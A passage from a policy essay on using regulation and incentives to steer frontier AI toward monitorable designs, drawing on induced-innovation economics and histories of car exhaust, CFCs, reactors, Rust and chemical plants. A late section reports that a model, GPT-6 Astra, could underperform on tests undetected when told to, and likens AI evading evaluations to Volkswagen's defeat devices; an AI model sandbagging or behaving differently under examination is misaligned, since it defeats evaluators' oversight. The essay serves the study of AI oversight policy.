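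*The Induced Innovation Hypothesis and Energy-Saving Technological Change* (1999) shows whether better household appliances reached customers, which patents don't. Newell, Jaffe and Stavins collected data, mainly from the catalogue of the American retailer Sears, on 735 room air conditioners, 275 central air conditioners and 415 gas water heaters sold between 1958 and 1993. They estimated how efficient the models on sale would have been if energy prices had stayed at their 1973 levels and the government had set no efficiency standards.

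| Improvement in average energy efficiency since 1973 | Room air conditioners | Central air conditioners (to 1988) | Gas water heaters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 29.7% | 58.9% | 11.2% |
| Caused by energy prices | 8.2 points | 16.1 points | 5.1 points |
| Caused by standards | 7.1 points | not estimated | 7.6 points |
| Caused by neither | 12.7 points | 36.8 points | −1.1 points |

The parts don't add up exactly because the effects interact. Prices account for a large share of the improvement, between a quarter and a half, but most of the progress in central air conditioners would have happened anyway.

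Newell and his co-authors also distinguished invention, in which a manufacturer learns to make a better appliance for the same money, from selection, in which it sells a more efficient model that it already knew how to make. Prices and rules had no measurable effect on the overall pace of invention, but they changed its direction for some products. Prices also clearly affected which of the feasible models went on sale, while efficiency standards seem mainly to have removed the least efficient ones. An AI rule might likewise work first through designs that developers already know how to build, so it would achieve little if none of those were both safe and capable.

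Labels made a difference too. Before the government required energy-efficiency labels on room air conditioners and water heaters, energy prices had no statistically clear effect on which models manufacturers offered. After the labels were required, prices had a strong effect, although Newell and colleagues caution that other changes may explain part of the difference. If AI developers had to publish their models' opaque serial depth, as Sheffield and colleagues want, customers who cared about monitoring could at least choose a shallower model.

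Popp reports that Aghion and colleagues studied cars and found that a 10 percent rise in fuel prices increased clean patents by nearly 10 percent and reduced dirty ones by about 6 percent. This is the best statistical support for the fourth premise, because research on the unwanted design fell as research on the alternative grew. An increase in clean patents alone could have meant that companies were doing more research of every kind.

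### Rules have a less consistent record than prices

The same study found that emissions regulations and research subsidies had little effect on car patents. Popp also describes work by Crabb and Johnson, who found that higher oil prices led to more patents on efficient cars but American fuel-economy standards did not. Knittel, who inferred technical progress from the vehicles themselves, found that the standards did help with cars but not trucks. European building codes and the US Clean Air Acts of 1970 and 1990 had better results. Patenting on car emission controls was highest under the two US laws, and the 1970 act brought in the catalytic converter.

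One likely reason for the difference is that a company gains from every further saving when fuel prices rise, but a standard gives it no reward for doing more than complying. Popp's work on scrubbers, which remove sulphur dioxide from the smoke of coal-fired power stations, shows this. Before 1990, US rules required most new coal plants to install scrubbers that removed 90 percent of the gas. Inventors patented many improvements that made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur.

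The 1990 Clean Air Act replaced this approach with tradable permits, so a plant that cut its emissions further could sell the permits it no longer needed. Inventors filed fewer scrubber patents, but scrubbers became more effective at removing sulfur dioxide, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95 percent of it. In AI, a limit on hidden computation would probably lead developers to look for ways to do more within the limit. Such innovation could make models harder to monitor.

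Noailly and Smeets studied more than 5,000 European firms and found that renewable energy's share of patents grew mainly because specialised renewable companies entered the field and specialised fossil-fuel companies left it. Companies that worked on both kept doing most of their research on fossil fuels. This is discouraging for AI, where a new company would need enormous sums to train a frontier model. If existing AI developers are as reluctant to change as those companies were, and new ones can't afford to enter, research will respond more slowly than it did in energy.

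The small number of frontier developers is an advantage for regulators. Calel and Dechezleprêtre found that companies in the European Union's emissions trading system filed 36.2 percent more low-carbon patents than similar companies outside it. This raised the EU's total by only 0.38 percent, because the regulated companies were a small part of the economy. A rule that bound the few companies training frontier models would cover a much larger share of the relevant research.

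### Why research follows the leader

These studies measure how much research moved but don't explain when it will keep going in the new direction by itself. Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues (2012), in *The Environment and Directed Technical Change*, built a model to answer that. Scientists in the model choose each period whether to improve clean or dirty machines, and a successful scientist earns the profits from the improved machine for one period. The expected profit from clean research, divided by the expected profit from dirty research, is

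(η_c / η_d) × (p_c / p_d)^(1/(1−α)) × (L_c / L_d) × (A_c / A_d).

Here η is the chance that research succeeds, p is the price of each sector's output, L is the number of workers using the sector's machines, A is how advanced those machines are, and α is the share of income spent on machines. The subscripts stand for clean and dirty. If the result is below 1, scientists work on dirty machines.

The last two factors favour the technology that is ahead, because a better technology attracts more users and gives scientists more to build on. The price factor favours the technology that is behind, because its output is scarcer and therefore more expensive. Whether the price factor outweighs the other two depends on how easily one technology can replace the other. If they are close substitutes, the price difference stays small and research goes to the technology that is ahead. A dirty technology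 that starts ahead then gets further ahead every year, even if clean technology would have been just as good with the same amount of research.

A temporary subsidy can break this pattern. It moves scientists to clean machines until those machines take the lead, and then profit keeps the scientists there. Acemoglu and colleagues measure substitutability by the elasticity of substitution. With their value of one-third for α, a temporary subsidy is enough to prevent an environmental disaster if the elasticity is at least 1.5 and the environment starts in good condition. Between 1 and 1.5, the government has to intervene permanently. Below 1, each technology needs the other, and the only way to prevent disaster is to stop economic growth.

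In a numerical example with an elasticity of 10, clean technology takes over 90 percent of production within 30 years. With an elasticity of 3, this takes more than a century, even if research switches to clean technology immediately. In the same model, taxing pollution without subsidising clean research is inefficient. In one version, the tax would have to start 40 times higher than if the government used both.

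Some AI designs can replace each other more easily than others. A model without loops can do nearly everything a looped one can, so the two are close substitutes. An AI that only makes predictions is a poor substitute for an agent, because customers who want a job done would still want the agent however good the predictions became. Temporary steering toward readable reasoning might therefore work, but keeping customers on a system that can't act would probably take a permanent rule.

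### A toy case

Suppose design A is worth 120 to customers and the safer design B is worth 100. Whichever design companies research improves by 10 percent a year, and the other does not improve. A company's revenue is proportional to its product's value, and companies research whichever design earns them more now. Without a rule, they all research A, so its 20 percent lead grows every year.

Now the government charges companies a fraction τ of their revenue from A. B becomes more profitable when

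(1 − τ) × 120 < 100,

which means τ must be more than 16.7 percent. Research moves to B, whose value after n years is 100 × 1.1ⁿ. It passes A's frozen value of 120 after ln(1.2)/ln(1.1) = 1.9 years. The government can then end the charge, because B now earns more without help.

After that, AI improves by 10 percent a year, just as it would have with A, but steering leaves it permanently about 1.9 years behind where A would have been. When companies begin selling B, customers also lose about 17 percent of the product's value. A research subsidy could avoid this initial loss by leaving A on sale while B catches up, though the same delay would build up in the meantime.

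The result depends most on how fast B improves. The table keeps A's potential growth at 10 percent a year and varies B's.

| B's improvement per year | Time to pass A's frozen level | B compared with an unsteered A after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.7 years | 48% lower, 6.8 years behind |
| 10% | 1.9 years | 17% lower, 1.9 years behind |
| 15% | 1.3 years | 30% higher, 2.8 years ahead |

If B improves by 15 percent a year, it overtakes even the unsteered version of A after about four years. Advocates hope for this case, in which the safer design was behind only because nobody had worked on it. If B improves by 5 percent a year, the loss keeps growing. If companies planned five years ahead, they would go back to A unless B were already 26 percent better, so the charge would have to last about 8.5 years instead of 3.7.

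The toy case also assumes that research on one design doesn't improve the other. Acemoglu and colleagues assume the same in their main model, reasoning that better fossil-fuel technology doesn't directly improve renewable energy. The assumption is less realistic for AI, where better training data and faster chips help almost every architecture. If research on B improved B by 10 percent a year and A by 5 percent, B would take 3.9 years to overtake A. If every improvement helped both designs equally, the delay would still be 1.9 years, but A would stay 20 percent ahead, so the government could never end the charge.

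Waiting makes steering more expensive. If the government starts five years later, A has grown to 193 while B is still at 100. The charge then has to exceed 48 percent, and B needs 6.9 years to catch up. Delay also makes steering more expensive in the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, and in one of their examples a ten-year delay is equivalent to losing 8.5 percent of consumption. But when the two designs share improvements, the gap grows more slowly and the case for acting early is weaker.

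In the toy case, every company pays the charge. A company abroad that kept researching A would be 1.9 years ahead of the companies the charge steered away from it, unless something like export controls on chips slowed it down.

Today's safer designs start either much closer to their rivals than B does or much further behind. By the cautious estimate used earlier, software alone makes AI training three times as efficient each year. At that rate, models without loops would close their largest estimated gap, 22 percent more compute, in a little over two months. Weight-sparse models, which need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute, would take between four and six years. This assumes someone solves the scaling problem that Gao and colleagues left open. Otherwise the safer design would stop improving long before it reached the frontier, and a charge on ordinary models would only make AI worse or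 more expensive.

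## What happened when governments steered other technologies

In the economic models, a government knows which design it wants and keeps its policy in place until research has moved toward it. Real governments often fail to do one or the other. The best-known successes are American limits on car exhaust and the international phase-out of chemicals that destroy ozone. Government money moved the whole nuclear power industry onto one design, but it was chosen for reasons other than safety. Programmers have begun moving to safer languages with little legal pressure. After more than thirty years of argument, no American chemical plant has yet had to obey a federal requirement to analyse safer processes.

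### Car exhaust and the catalytic converter

In the 1950s Kenneth Hahn, a Los Angeles County supervisor, wanted to require emission controls on cars sold in the county. The county's lawyers stopped him with an opinion that any such requirement would be "arbitrary, capricious, and void" until someone had perfected a satisfactory device and put it on the market (quoted in the National Academies' *State and Federal Standards for Mobile-Source Emissions*, 2006). This gave carmakers a good reason not to perfect one. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to compete on pollution controls, and they settled.

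Congress reversed the lawyers' logic in the Clean Air Act of 1970. A technology-forcing rule is a legal requirement that existing technology cannot yet meet, set to make industry invent the means. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth (2016) calls this act probably the most famous American example. New cars had to emit 90 percent less than before. According to *Milestones*, a timeline from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), they could emit at most 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons and 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide per mile by 1975, and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides by 1976. Congress wrote the limits, the deadlines and the enforcement programme into the law itself because it was dissatisfied with earlier progress, as MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program* explains. (MECA is the trade association of companies that make emission controls.)

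Lee Iacocca, then an executive vice president of Ford, warned that the 1970 clean air bill "could prevent continued production of automobiles". The Cry Wolf Project's *Clean Air Act of 1970* lists this and similar predictions as false alarms, but the industry's concern had some basis. John German, a former EPA official, told the motoring publisher Hagerty that the government was mandating technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time".

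The French-born engineer Eugene Houdry had already patented a catalytic converter for cars in the 1950s. Inside it, exhaust flows over a surface coated with platinum or a similar metal, where unburned fuel and carbon monoxide react with oxygen to form water and carbon dioxide. But refiners added lead to petrol, and lead coats the metal and stops the reaction. The converter became practical only after the government also made large petrol stations sell unleaded fuel, starting in 1974.

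In 1973 EPA postponed the hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide limits by a year, and further delays followed. In 1977 Congress moved the hydrocarbon limit to 1980 and the carbon monoxide limit to 1981, and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1.0 gram, two and a half times the original figure. Even so, the interim limits were strict enough that most new American cars had a catalytic converter by the 1975 model year.

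Before catalytic converters arrived, manufacturers cut car emissions by lowering engine compression, delaying the spark and feeding some exhaust back into the cylinders, which reduced power and fuel economy. It is hard to say by how much, because in 1972 American manufacturers began quoting engine power with the usual accessories attached, so published horsepower fell even for unchanged engines. The 1973 oil crisis also made buyers want smaller cars.

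Because the converter cleaned the exhaust after combustion, engineers could tune the engine for efficiency again, which reversed some of the loss. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove, because the converter has to take oxygen away from them while adding it to the other pollutants. A three-way converter can do both, but only if the engine burns about 14.7 parts of air to one part of petrol by weight. Manufacturers therefore put an oxygen sensor in the exhaust and connected it to a small computer that kept correcting the mixture. Engineers then used the computer to control spark timing and fuel injection too, which improved power and economy. *Environmental regulation and technological development in the U.S. auto industry* (Johnson, 2016) treats the converter and this rethinking of combustion as part of the same history.

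Cars are now 99 percent cleaner than in 1970, according to law professor Ann Carlson in Live Science's *California declared war on smog in the 1970s*. A car that was exactly 90 percent cleaner would emit ten times as much as today's cars.

The law almost certainly caused the change in emissions. Drivers get very little of the benefit from their own cleaner exhaust, so few would have paid for a converter. Legal Planet's *Weakening Vehicle Standards Ignores Decades of Successful Innovation* (2018) reports that patents on emission controls surged each time the limits tightened, which agrees with the patent evidence Popp reviewed. It is less certain that the law caused the recovery in performance. Computer chips were getting cheaper anyway, and high petrol prices and fuel-economy rules gave manufacturers further reasons to use them. Without cheap electronics, the same law might have caused a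 lasting loss of power.

This case also offers limited evidence about architecture, because a law meant to force new technology left the industry's basic engine design in place. The catalytic converter was added to the existing engine, much as a filter is added to a chatbot's output. Honda did redesign combustion itself, and its CVCC engine met the original 1975 limits without a converter. But Honda later adopted converters too, and the conventional petrol engine remained dominant.

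### Replacing the chemicals that destroyed ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were excellent refrigerants and spray propellants because they were neither flammable nor toxic. But they also destroyed ozone in the upper atmosphere, where it blocks ultraviolet light. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, industrial countries agreed to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. They later agreed to stop nearly all production by 1996.

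The Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* reports that 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out worldwide by 2010. The EPA reports that the US phase-out of the most damaging group was four to six years faster, covered 13 more chemicals and cost 30 percent less than the government had predicted in 1990.

Accounts differ on whether the treaty led to the CFC substitutes or resulted from them. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, argues that the technology came first. DuPont, the largest CFC producer with a quarter of the market, identified a replacement called HFC-134a in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. By 1988 the head of its CFC division was talking about a billion-pound market for alternatives. On this account, governments agreed to a ban because the leading company was ready to profit from it.

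To test this, Dugoua (2021), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, tracked American patents and scientific articles on 14 candidate substitutes. She compared them with molecules that had similar uses but nothing to do with ozone, so that she would not mistake a general boom in chemical research for an effect of the treaty. After countries signed it, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent relative to the comparison group, according to the London School of Economics' summary. In the 2025 version, Dugoua argues against the idea that such agreements happen only when they cost the participants little.

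These accounts are more compatible than their advocates suggest. Companies had a likely substitute before the treaty, and the treaty gave them a commercial reason to finish developing it. Much work remained between patenting a chemical process and using the chemical in refrigerators. HFC-134a did not mix with the mineral oil in existing compressors, for example, so manufacturers had to develop and test new lubricants. DuPont had its patent in 1980, but in 1988 its chairman still told the US Senate that the evidence didn't point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". CFCs were cheap and worked well, so the company had little reason to sell a more expensive replacement until governments restricted CFCs.

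Customers lost little, since refrigerators still kept food cold. But HFC-134a warms the climate more than a thousand times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide. By 2015 the treaty's members were discussing what could replace HFCs in turn. C2ES (2015), an American climate policy organisation, lists their worries, including whether a few companies' patents would keep others from using the new chemicals. In 2016 the members agreed to phase down HFCs too.

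The Montreal Protocol restricted chemicals based on their harm to the ozone layer, and industry chose substitutes that met those limits. AI developers could likewise comply with a limit on hidden computation by adding more units to each layer or training models to pack more meaning into each word. Either change might make the models harder to understand.

### The reactor from the submarine

A nuclear reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away and, in most designs, a moderator to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Light-water reactors use ordinary water for both. In the early years of civilian nuclear power, gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*. Heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, was another option.

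The US Navy wanted a reactor small enough for a submarine, and light-water reactors could be made compact. The Navy paid to develop them, and the commercial version grew largely out of its programme, according to a study for the government laboratory NREL. The first full-scale American nuclear power station, which opened at Shippingport in 1957, used a reactor derived from naval work. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold light-water plants at fixed prices, many of them at a loss, to get utilities to order more.

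By the end of 1975, light-water reactors dominated the world reactor market. Britain and France had tried for 15 years to make gas-cooled graphite reactors the standard, but they sold the last one to Spain in 1967, and ten years later no manufacturer offered the design. This account comes from the historians Bupp and Derian, quoted in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*.

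In *Nuclear Power Reactors* (1990), Cowan uses this history to illustrate Arthur's theory of lock-in. He describes light water as a technology that people consider inferior, and attributes its dominance largely to early adoption and heavy development by the Navy. Liebowitz and Margolis expected the owner of a better design to break a lock-in by selling below cost, but here the companies that sold below cost already had the leading design.

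The choice of light water affected safety. Just after shutdown, a reactor still produces about 6 percent of the heat it produced while running, or about 180 megawatts for a reactor that was producing 3,000. A light-water reactor's compact core has little material to absorb that heat, so it depends on a continuing supply of water. A large graphite core heats up much more slowly. At Fukushima in 2011, the operators lost the power that ran the cooling systems, and three cores melted. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that dependence on light water kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

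Nobody built enough of the blocked alternatives to light-water reactors to know whether they were "both safer and more economical", as Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) describes them. The record of those that people did build doesn't support the claim either. A graphite reactor at Windscale in England caught fire in 1957, and Dungeness B, one of Britain's later gas-cooled stations, took from 1965 to 1983 to supply any electricity. These designs might have turned out better with as much money and practice as light water received.

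This is still strong evidence that a government can change an industry's architecture. Here it did so by funding research and being the first customer, without imposing any rule. However, the Navy was looking for a good submarine engine. A government that backed an AI architecture early could have the same influence, and the effects would be just as hard to undo if it had chosen for the wrong reasons or misjudged what was safe.

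### Programming languages that rule out memory errors

A program keeps its data in numbered locations in the computer's memory. In the older languages C and C++, the programmer decides when the program can reuse a location. Suppose a program deletes a customer's record but keeps the number of its location. If the program later uses that number, it may read whatever is there now. An attacker who can control what is there may be able to take over the program. In another common error, a program writes 120 characters into a space meant for 100 and overwrites the data next to it.

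Rust, whose first stable version appeared in 2015, prevents most such errors through rules about ownership. Every piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner is finished. Other parts of the program can borrow access to the data. Rust's compiler, which translates the program into machine instructions before it can run, rejects any program in which borrowed access might outlast the data or in which one part could change data while another is reading it.

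These checks don't slow the finished program, because the compiler has already done them. Rust does check positions in a list while the program runs, but this usually has little effect on speed. Java had prevented most memory errors since the 1990s, but it cleans up memory while the program runs, which makes it a poor choice for the lowest layers of an operating system. Developers of that kind of software had to choose between safety and performance until Rust's design removed most of the trade-off.

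Google's Android phone operating system has the best published figures. Its memory-safety flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024, and their share of all its vulnerabilities fell from 76 to 24 percent, according to The Tech Tribune's *Android Moves to Rust; Cuts Memory Vulnerabilities by 68%*. In 2025 the share fell below 20 percent for the first time. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google's engineers achieved this mainly by writing new code in safer languages, without rewriting all the old code.

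Vander Stoep, who works on Android's security, estimates that Android's C and C++ code has historically had about 1,000 memory-safety flaws per million lines. His team has found one such flaw in about 5 million lines of Rust, and found it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, which he describes as a more than thousandfold improvement. One flaw is too few to estimate a rate reliably, and people have had much longer to find flaws in the older code. But even if the Rust code had another 49 undiscovered flaws, its rate would be 10 per million lines, a hundredth of the older rate.

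The safer language was also quicker to work with. Changes written in Rust needed about 20 percent fewer revisions than similar-sized C++ changes and spent 25 percent less time in review. Google had to withdraw medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Engineers were not randomly assigned a language, so some of the difference may come from the kind of work they chose to do in Rust. But many of them used both languages, which makes it less likely that Rust simply attracted better programmers.

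Government had little to do with Android's move to memory-safe languages. Google began prioritising safer code in 2019. The US National Security Agency first recommended memory-safe languages in 2022, and the White House did the same in 2024. Neither recommendation bound Google. Official guidance may have persuaded slower companies, but it can't have started Android's move. Google also has a stronger private motive for memory safety than most AI developers have for monitorability, because it pays to fix every flaw and its phones' reputation suffers when attackers exploit one. The safety tax on the move was probably negative, and Google recognised the benefit.

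A strict rule might even have caused trouble. About 4 percent of Android's Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things the compiler can't verify, such as controlling hardware directly. Vander Stoep says an operating system needs some such code, so a ban wouldn't work. A rule for AI architectures would probably need similar exceptions, and inspectors would have to check how developers used them.

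### Chemical plants with less to leak

The idea of inherently safer design in chemical engineering comes from Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI. After an explosion at a plant in Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974, he argued that engineers should try to remove hazards, such as a tank that could leak, before adding equipment to control them.

Chemical safety is the closest of the five cases to the argument for safer AI architectures. EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026) lists four ways to make a chemical process safer by design: use less of a dangerous substance, replace it with a safer one, use it under milder conditions, or simplify the process. Plants add blast walls, alarms and checklists afterwards, much as developers add filters and monitors to AI systems.

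New Jersey and Contra Costa County, a refining area near San Francisco, require some plants to analyse inherently safer options. Nobody has shown whether this prevents accidents. In 2019 EPA compared accident rates and found them no lower in places with such rules. Three years later it decided the comparison meant little, because the relevant New Jersey industries had only zero to two accidents a year. If a state averages one accident a year, chance alone can produce from about 4 to 17 in a decade. A rule that halved the risk would reduce the expected number to about 5, which is still within that range.

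Federal policy has changed with each president. EPA asked for comments on requiring safer technology in 1995, and in January 2017 it adopted its first requirement that companies analyse such technology. The first Trump administration removed the requirement in 2019, before any company had to comply. The Biden administration restored a stronger version in 2024, and in February 2026 the second Trump administration proposed to remove most of it. The 2024 rule's compliance date of 10 May 2027 stands until a new rule is final, according to *RMP Rulemaking Redux*, by the law firm Beveridge & Diamond. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, wrote in August 2026 that it expected the final rule late that year (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). The Office of Management and Budget has since listed the rule as still at the proposal stage.

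The 2024 rule requires refineries and chemical manufacturers to analyse safer alternatives. About 660 of the riskier facilities must also assess whether those alternatives are practicable and adopt at least one protective measure, which can be a blast wall or a combination of other safeguards. EPA now estimates that these duties would cost the riskier facilities $209 million a year. Their accidents cost an average of $278 million a year from 2014 to 2023, so the rule would have to prevent about 75 percent of that damage to pay for itself. EPA has no evidence that it would. But the $278 million leaves out some kinds of damage, and ten years of ordinary accidents provide little evidence about the rare disasters that inherently safer design is mainly supposed to prevent.

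Refineries that use hydrogen fluoride to make high-octane petrol show why substitution is hard even when a substitute exists. The chemical is lethal at 30 parts per million. Other refineries use sulphuric acid, and Chevron started up a plant in 2021 that uses a less volatile liquid. But modifying or replacing an existing unit costs between $50 million and $900 million. According to EPA, a redesigned process can also introduce hazards that engineers don't foresee.

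The 2026 proposal would keep the analysis only for new processes, where changing the design is cheapest. Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Risk Management Programs* (2026) objects that nobody has built a refinery in the United States since 1977, so the rule would have little effect on existing refineries, which still have frequent accidents.

Even the trend in accidents is in dispute. EPA counted 81 accidents at its most closely regulated group of facilities in 2023, down from 147 in 2014. SEJ's *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026) reports that releases that injured or killed people rose by nearly 50 percent in recent years. The two figures measure different things and could both be right, so regulators have no agreed number to show whether a safer-design rule is working or is needed at all.

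### Conditions for success

The two rules that worked had a measurable target, a substitute in sight, a small number of producers and a deadline that companies believed.

| Case | Measure of the safety property | Substitute when government acted | Producers who had to change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car exhaust | Grams per mile | Patented, but not yet practical | A few large carmakers | Set in law, then postponed |
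| CFCs | Tonnes produced | Known, but not developed for most uses | A few chemical companies | Set by treaty, then brought forward |
| Reactors | None used to choose the design | Several, with less development | A few manufacturers | None |
| Memory safety | Compiler checks, flaws found | Available | Every software company | None |
| Chemical plants | No agreed measure | Available for some processes, expensive to retrofit | About 660 facilities under the strictest duties | Withdrawn once, now in doubt |

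Five famous cases are not enough to prove that all four conditions are necessary. The successful rules met all four and the chemical rule failed to meet several, so nobody can separate the effects of the individual conditions. But there are independent reasons to think each one matters.

A company that can't tell whether it has complied will spend its money on lawyers and paperwork. A measurable target also let outside inventors compete, since anyone with a cleaner engine could prove it with the same test.

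When no substitute is in sight, a regulatory deadline works only if someone invents one in time. In 1990 California required 2 percent of large carmakers' sales in the state to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, which in practice meant battery-powered cars. The batteries weren't good enough, and the state dropped the 1998 requirement in 1996. The deadline Congress set in 1970 for cutting car emissions had a better chance, because the chemistry of the catalytic converter was known and the main obstacle was lead in the fuel, which government could remove.

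A rule is easier to enforce when there are few producers, and each producer can be confident that its rivals face the same expense. Having few producers doesn't guarantee a good result, as nuclear power shows.

A deadline can be credible even if it moves. Carmakers got five or six extra years to meet the final limits on hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide, but they faced interim limits throughout and had no reason to expect the government to abandon the final ones. By contrast, chemical companies that ignored the 2017 rule lost nothing. Political support for forcing technology can also fade after a success. Curtis Moore, a former Senate lawyer, complained that when Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1990, it repealed or abandoned the technology-forcing parts and limited people's protection to what technology supposedly allowed.

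### The same conditions in frontier AI

AI compares worst with these other technologies on measurement. A tailpipe test measures the harmful gas itself, but nobody can measure how likely a model is to cause a catastrophe, so regulators would have to use a proxy, such as opaque serial depth or OpenAI's monitorability scores. Serious AI accidents may be even rarer than chemical accidents in New Jersey, so it could take decades of data to learn whether the proxy was good.

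Direct tests can also fail when the product behaves differently under examination. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that its diesel cars contained software that recognised official emissions tests and turned on the full pollution controls only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model might learn to do something similar without its developer intending it. When OpenAI's testers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on tests, it could already do so without being detected. A measure like opaque serial depth avoids this problem because inspectors calculate it from the model's design rather than from its behaviour during a test. They would still need to confirm that the design they were given is the one the company runs.

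Only some AI designs have substitutes. Ordinary models can replace looped ones with a little more training compute, so they are closer to ready than the catalytic converter was in 1970. Weight-sparse models are so far behind the frontier that a rule requiring them would be more like California's bet that batteries would improve.

Frontier AI has few producers, perhaps fewer than the car and chemical industries had. But it resembles the CFC case less than this suggests, because another AI developer with enough computing power can copy an architecture from a published paper, while a chemical company needs a factory to copy a rival's refrigerant.

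The largest difference between AI and these technologies is timing. Carmakers had about four years to meet the first limits. With that much notice, an AI rule written for today's architectures could be irrelevant by the time it took effect. The chemical rule that EPA proposed in August 2022 has a compliance date in May 2027, so an AI rule on the same schedule would have been proposed before ChatGPT was released.

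But the rapid turnover of AI models also removes the problem that blocked efforts to make chemical plants safer. Refineries stay in service for decades, as would the expensive units that regulators wanted to replace. Companies replace frontier models within a year or two, so a rule that covered only new models would soon cover nearly all use, and developers could comply while designing models they already planned to build. A limit on looping could apply to training runs that start six months after its adoption, since developers already know how to build models without loops. But nobody could confidently set a date for requiring fully traceable models.

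## Standards and laws that target a design property

Congress could limit car exhaust because engineers already knew how to measure it. A law on AI architecture likewise needs a property that lawyers can define and inspectors can check. Readable reasoning is the best candidate so far, but even people who think hidden reasoning is dangerous disagree about what a rule against it should say.

A design standard prescribes or forbids a particular way of building something, while a performance standard sets a result and leaves the method open. A disclosure duty only makes developers tell someone what they have built. For hidden reasoning, such rules might read like this:

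| Rule | Possible wording | What an inspector needs |
|---|---|---|
| Ban (design standard) | Only readable text may carry results back to a layer the model has already used. | The model's code |
| Cap (design standard) | Opaque serial depth may not exceed a stated number of steps. | The architecture and an agreed method of calculation |
| Performance standard | A monitor must catch a stated share of misbehaviour in approved tests. | The running model and its chain of thought |
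| Disclosure duty | Developers must report the depth and test results of their models. | A way to confirm the report |

An inspector can check compliance with a ban or a cap without running the model, but neither rule measures whether anyone would catch the model misbehaving. A performance standard does, so methods that don't count toward a design standard can help a developer meet it. For example, Guan and colleagues found that a monitor does better when someone asks the model follow-up questions and gives the monitor the reasoning behind the replies. A developer could use such questioning to meet a performance standard with a deeper model, but it wouldn't count toward compliance with a ban.

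### A line or a number

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra was partly about what counts as hidden reasoning. Some critics define it by architecture and would forbid any design in which a result can return to the bottom layer as unreadable numbers instead of text. Others prefer to count steps, because even an ordinary model does thousands of hidden steps before each word. They argue that a 128-layer model that runs its layers eight times should be no harder to monitor than a model with 1,024 separate layers, so a law that forbids only the first makes little sense. OpenAI defends Astra by counting steps, saying that its depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

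Supporters of the categorical line compare it to the taboo on nuclear weapons. That taboo doesn't depend on how much damage a weapon does, since the smallest nuclear weapons are less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the taboo works because it has an obvious stopping point. Once countries accept small nuclear weapons, no particular size is a natural place to stop. Likewise, if two loops are acceptable, it is hard to justify banning three.

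Singling out loops also makes practical sense because, without them, depth takes so many resources that developers hardly need a law to limit it.

However, a taboo on looping would be harder to enforce than the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Everyone can tell when a country has used a nuclear weapon, but looping leaves no obvious trace outside the company. Months after Astra's release, outsiders were still relying on press reports to say whether it loops.

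Rules can combine a principle with a numerical limit, as they do in sport. Anti-doping rules forbid doping itself, but the authorities also set numerical limits because some of the substances occur naturally in athletes' bodies and tests are sometimes wrong. People understand that the limit is a tool for enforcement and that an athlete can cheat without exceeding it. The cyclist Lance Armstrong boasted that he had never failed a test, but investigators caught him through his teammates' testimony. An AI law could similarly fine companies only for exceeding a numerical limit, while researchers and customers criticise them for anything that defeats the law's purpose.

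So far there is no number. Frontier developers don't publish how many layers their models have, so outsiders can't even turn "within a factor of two of GPT-4" into a count of steps. Suppose a government chose 17,000 steps, the depth that Sheffield and colleagues found no open-weight text-reasoning model to exceed. With the 73 steps per layer used in the earlier examples, that would allow 232 layers. A design with two opening layers, four looped layers and two closing layers could then make 57 passes through the loop:

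(2 + 4 × 57 + 2) × 73 = 16,936.

A cap high enough to allow every existing model would also allow a small model to loop very heavily. A much lower cap would prevent that, but it would also ban some ordinary models that nobody has complained about.

Governments have failed to agree on this kind of number before. In early 1963 the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, and the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* argues that both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept, not findings from seismology. The treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests, the ones that needed intrusive inspections. An AI rule could have a similar gap if negotiators exclude models that companies use only internally because those are the hardest for outsiders to check.

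The industry's norm doesn't settle the dispute either. In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, through which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers cooperate on safety, published an issue brief also titled *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. It recommends that developers, all else equal, prefer architectures that need a chain of thought for long reasoning, at least until researchers can learn as much from a model's internal numbers. A model that loops its layers twice still needs a chain of thought for long problems, so OpenAI could argue that Astra complies. Critics could reply that the brief treats harm to monitoring as a significant drawback of any architecture with hidden reasoning.

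The Forum's brief also suggests that developers might reject a change that would make a model slightly more capable but its reasoning much less legible. This would steer development toward safer designs without a law, and developers would forgo only a little capability. But the brief allows other considerations to override its recommendations, so a developer that wants the extra capability can take it and still claim to follow the norm.

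### Complying without becoming safer

A ban on looping layers is easy to get around when the model loops only a few times. A developer whose model runs 22 layers twice can store a second copy of them and run all 44 once. After a little more training the copies differ, and the model is an ordinary 44-layer transformer, as deep as before and probably no easier to monitor.

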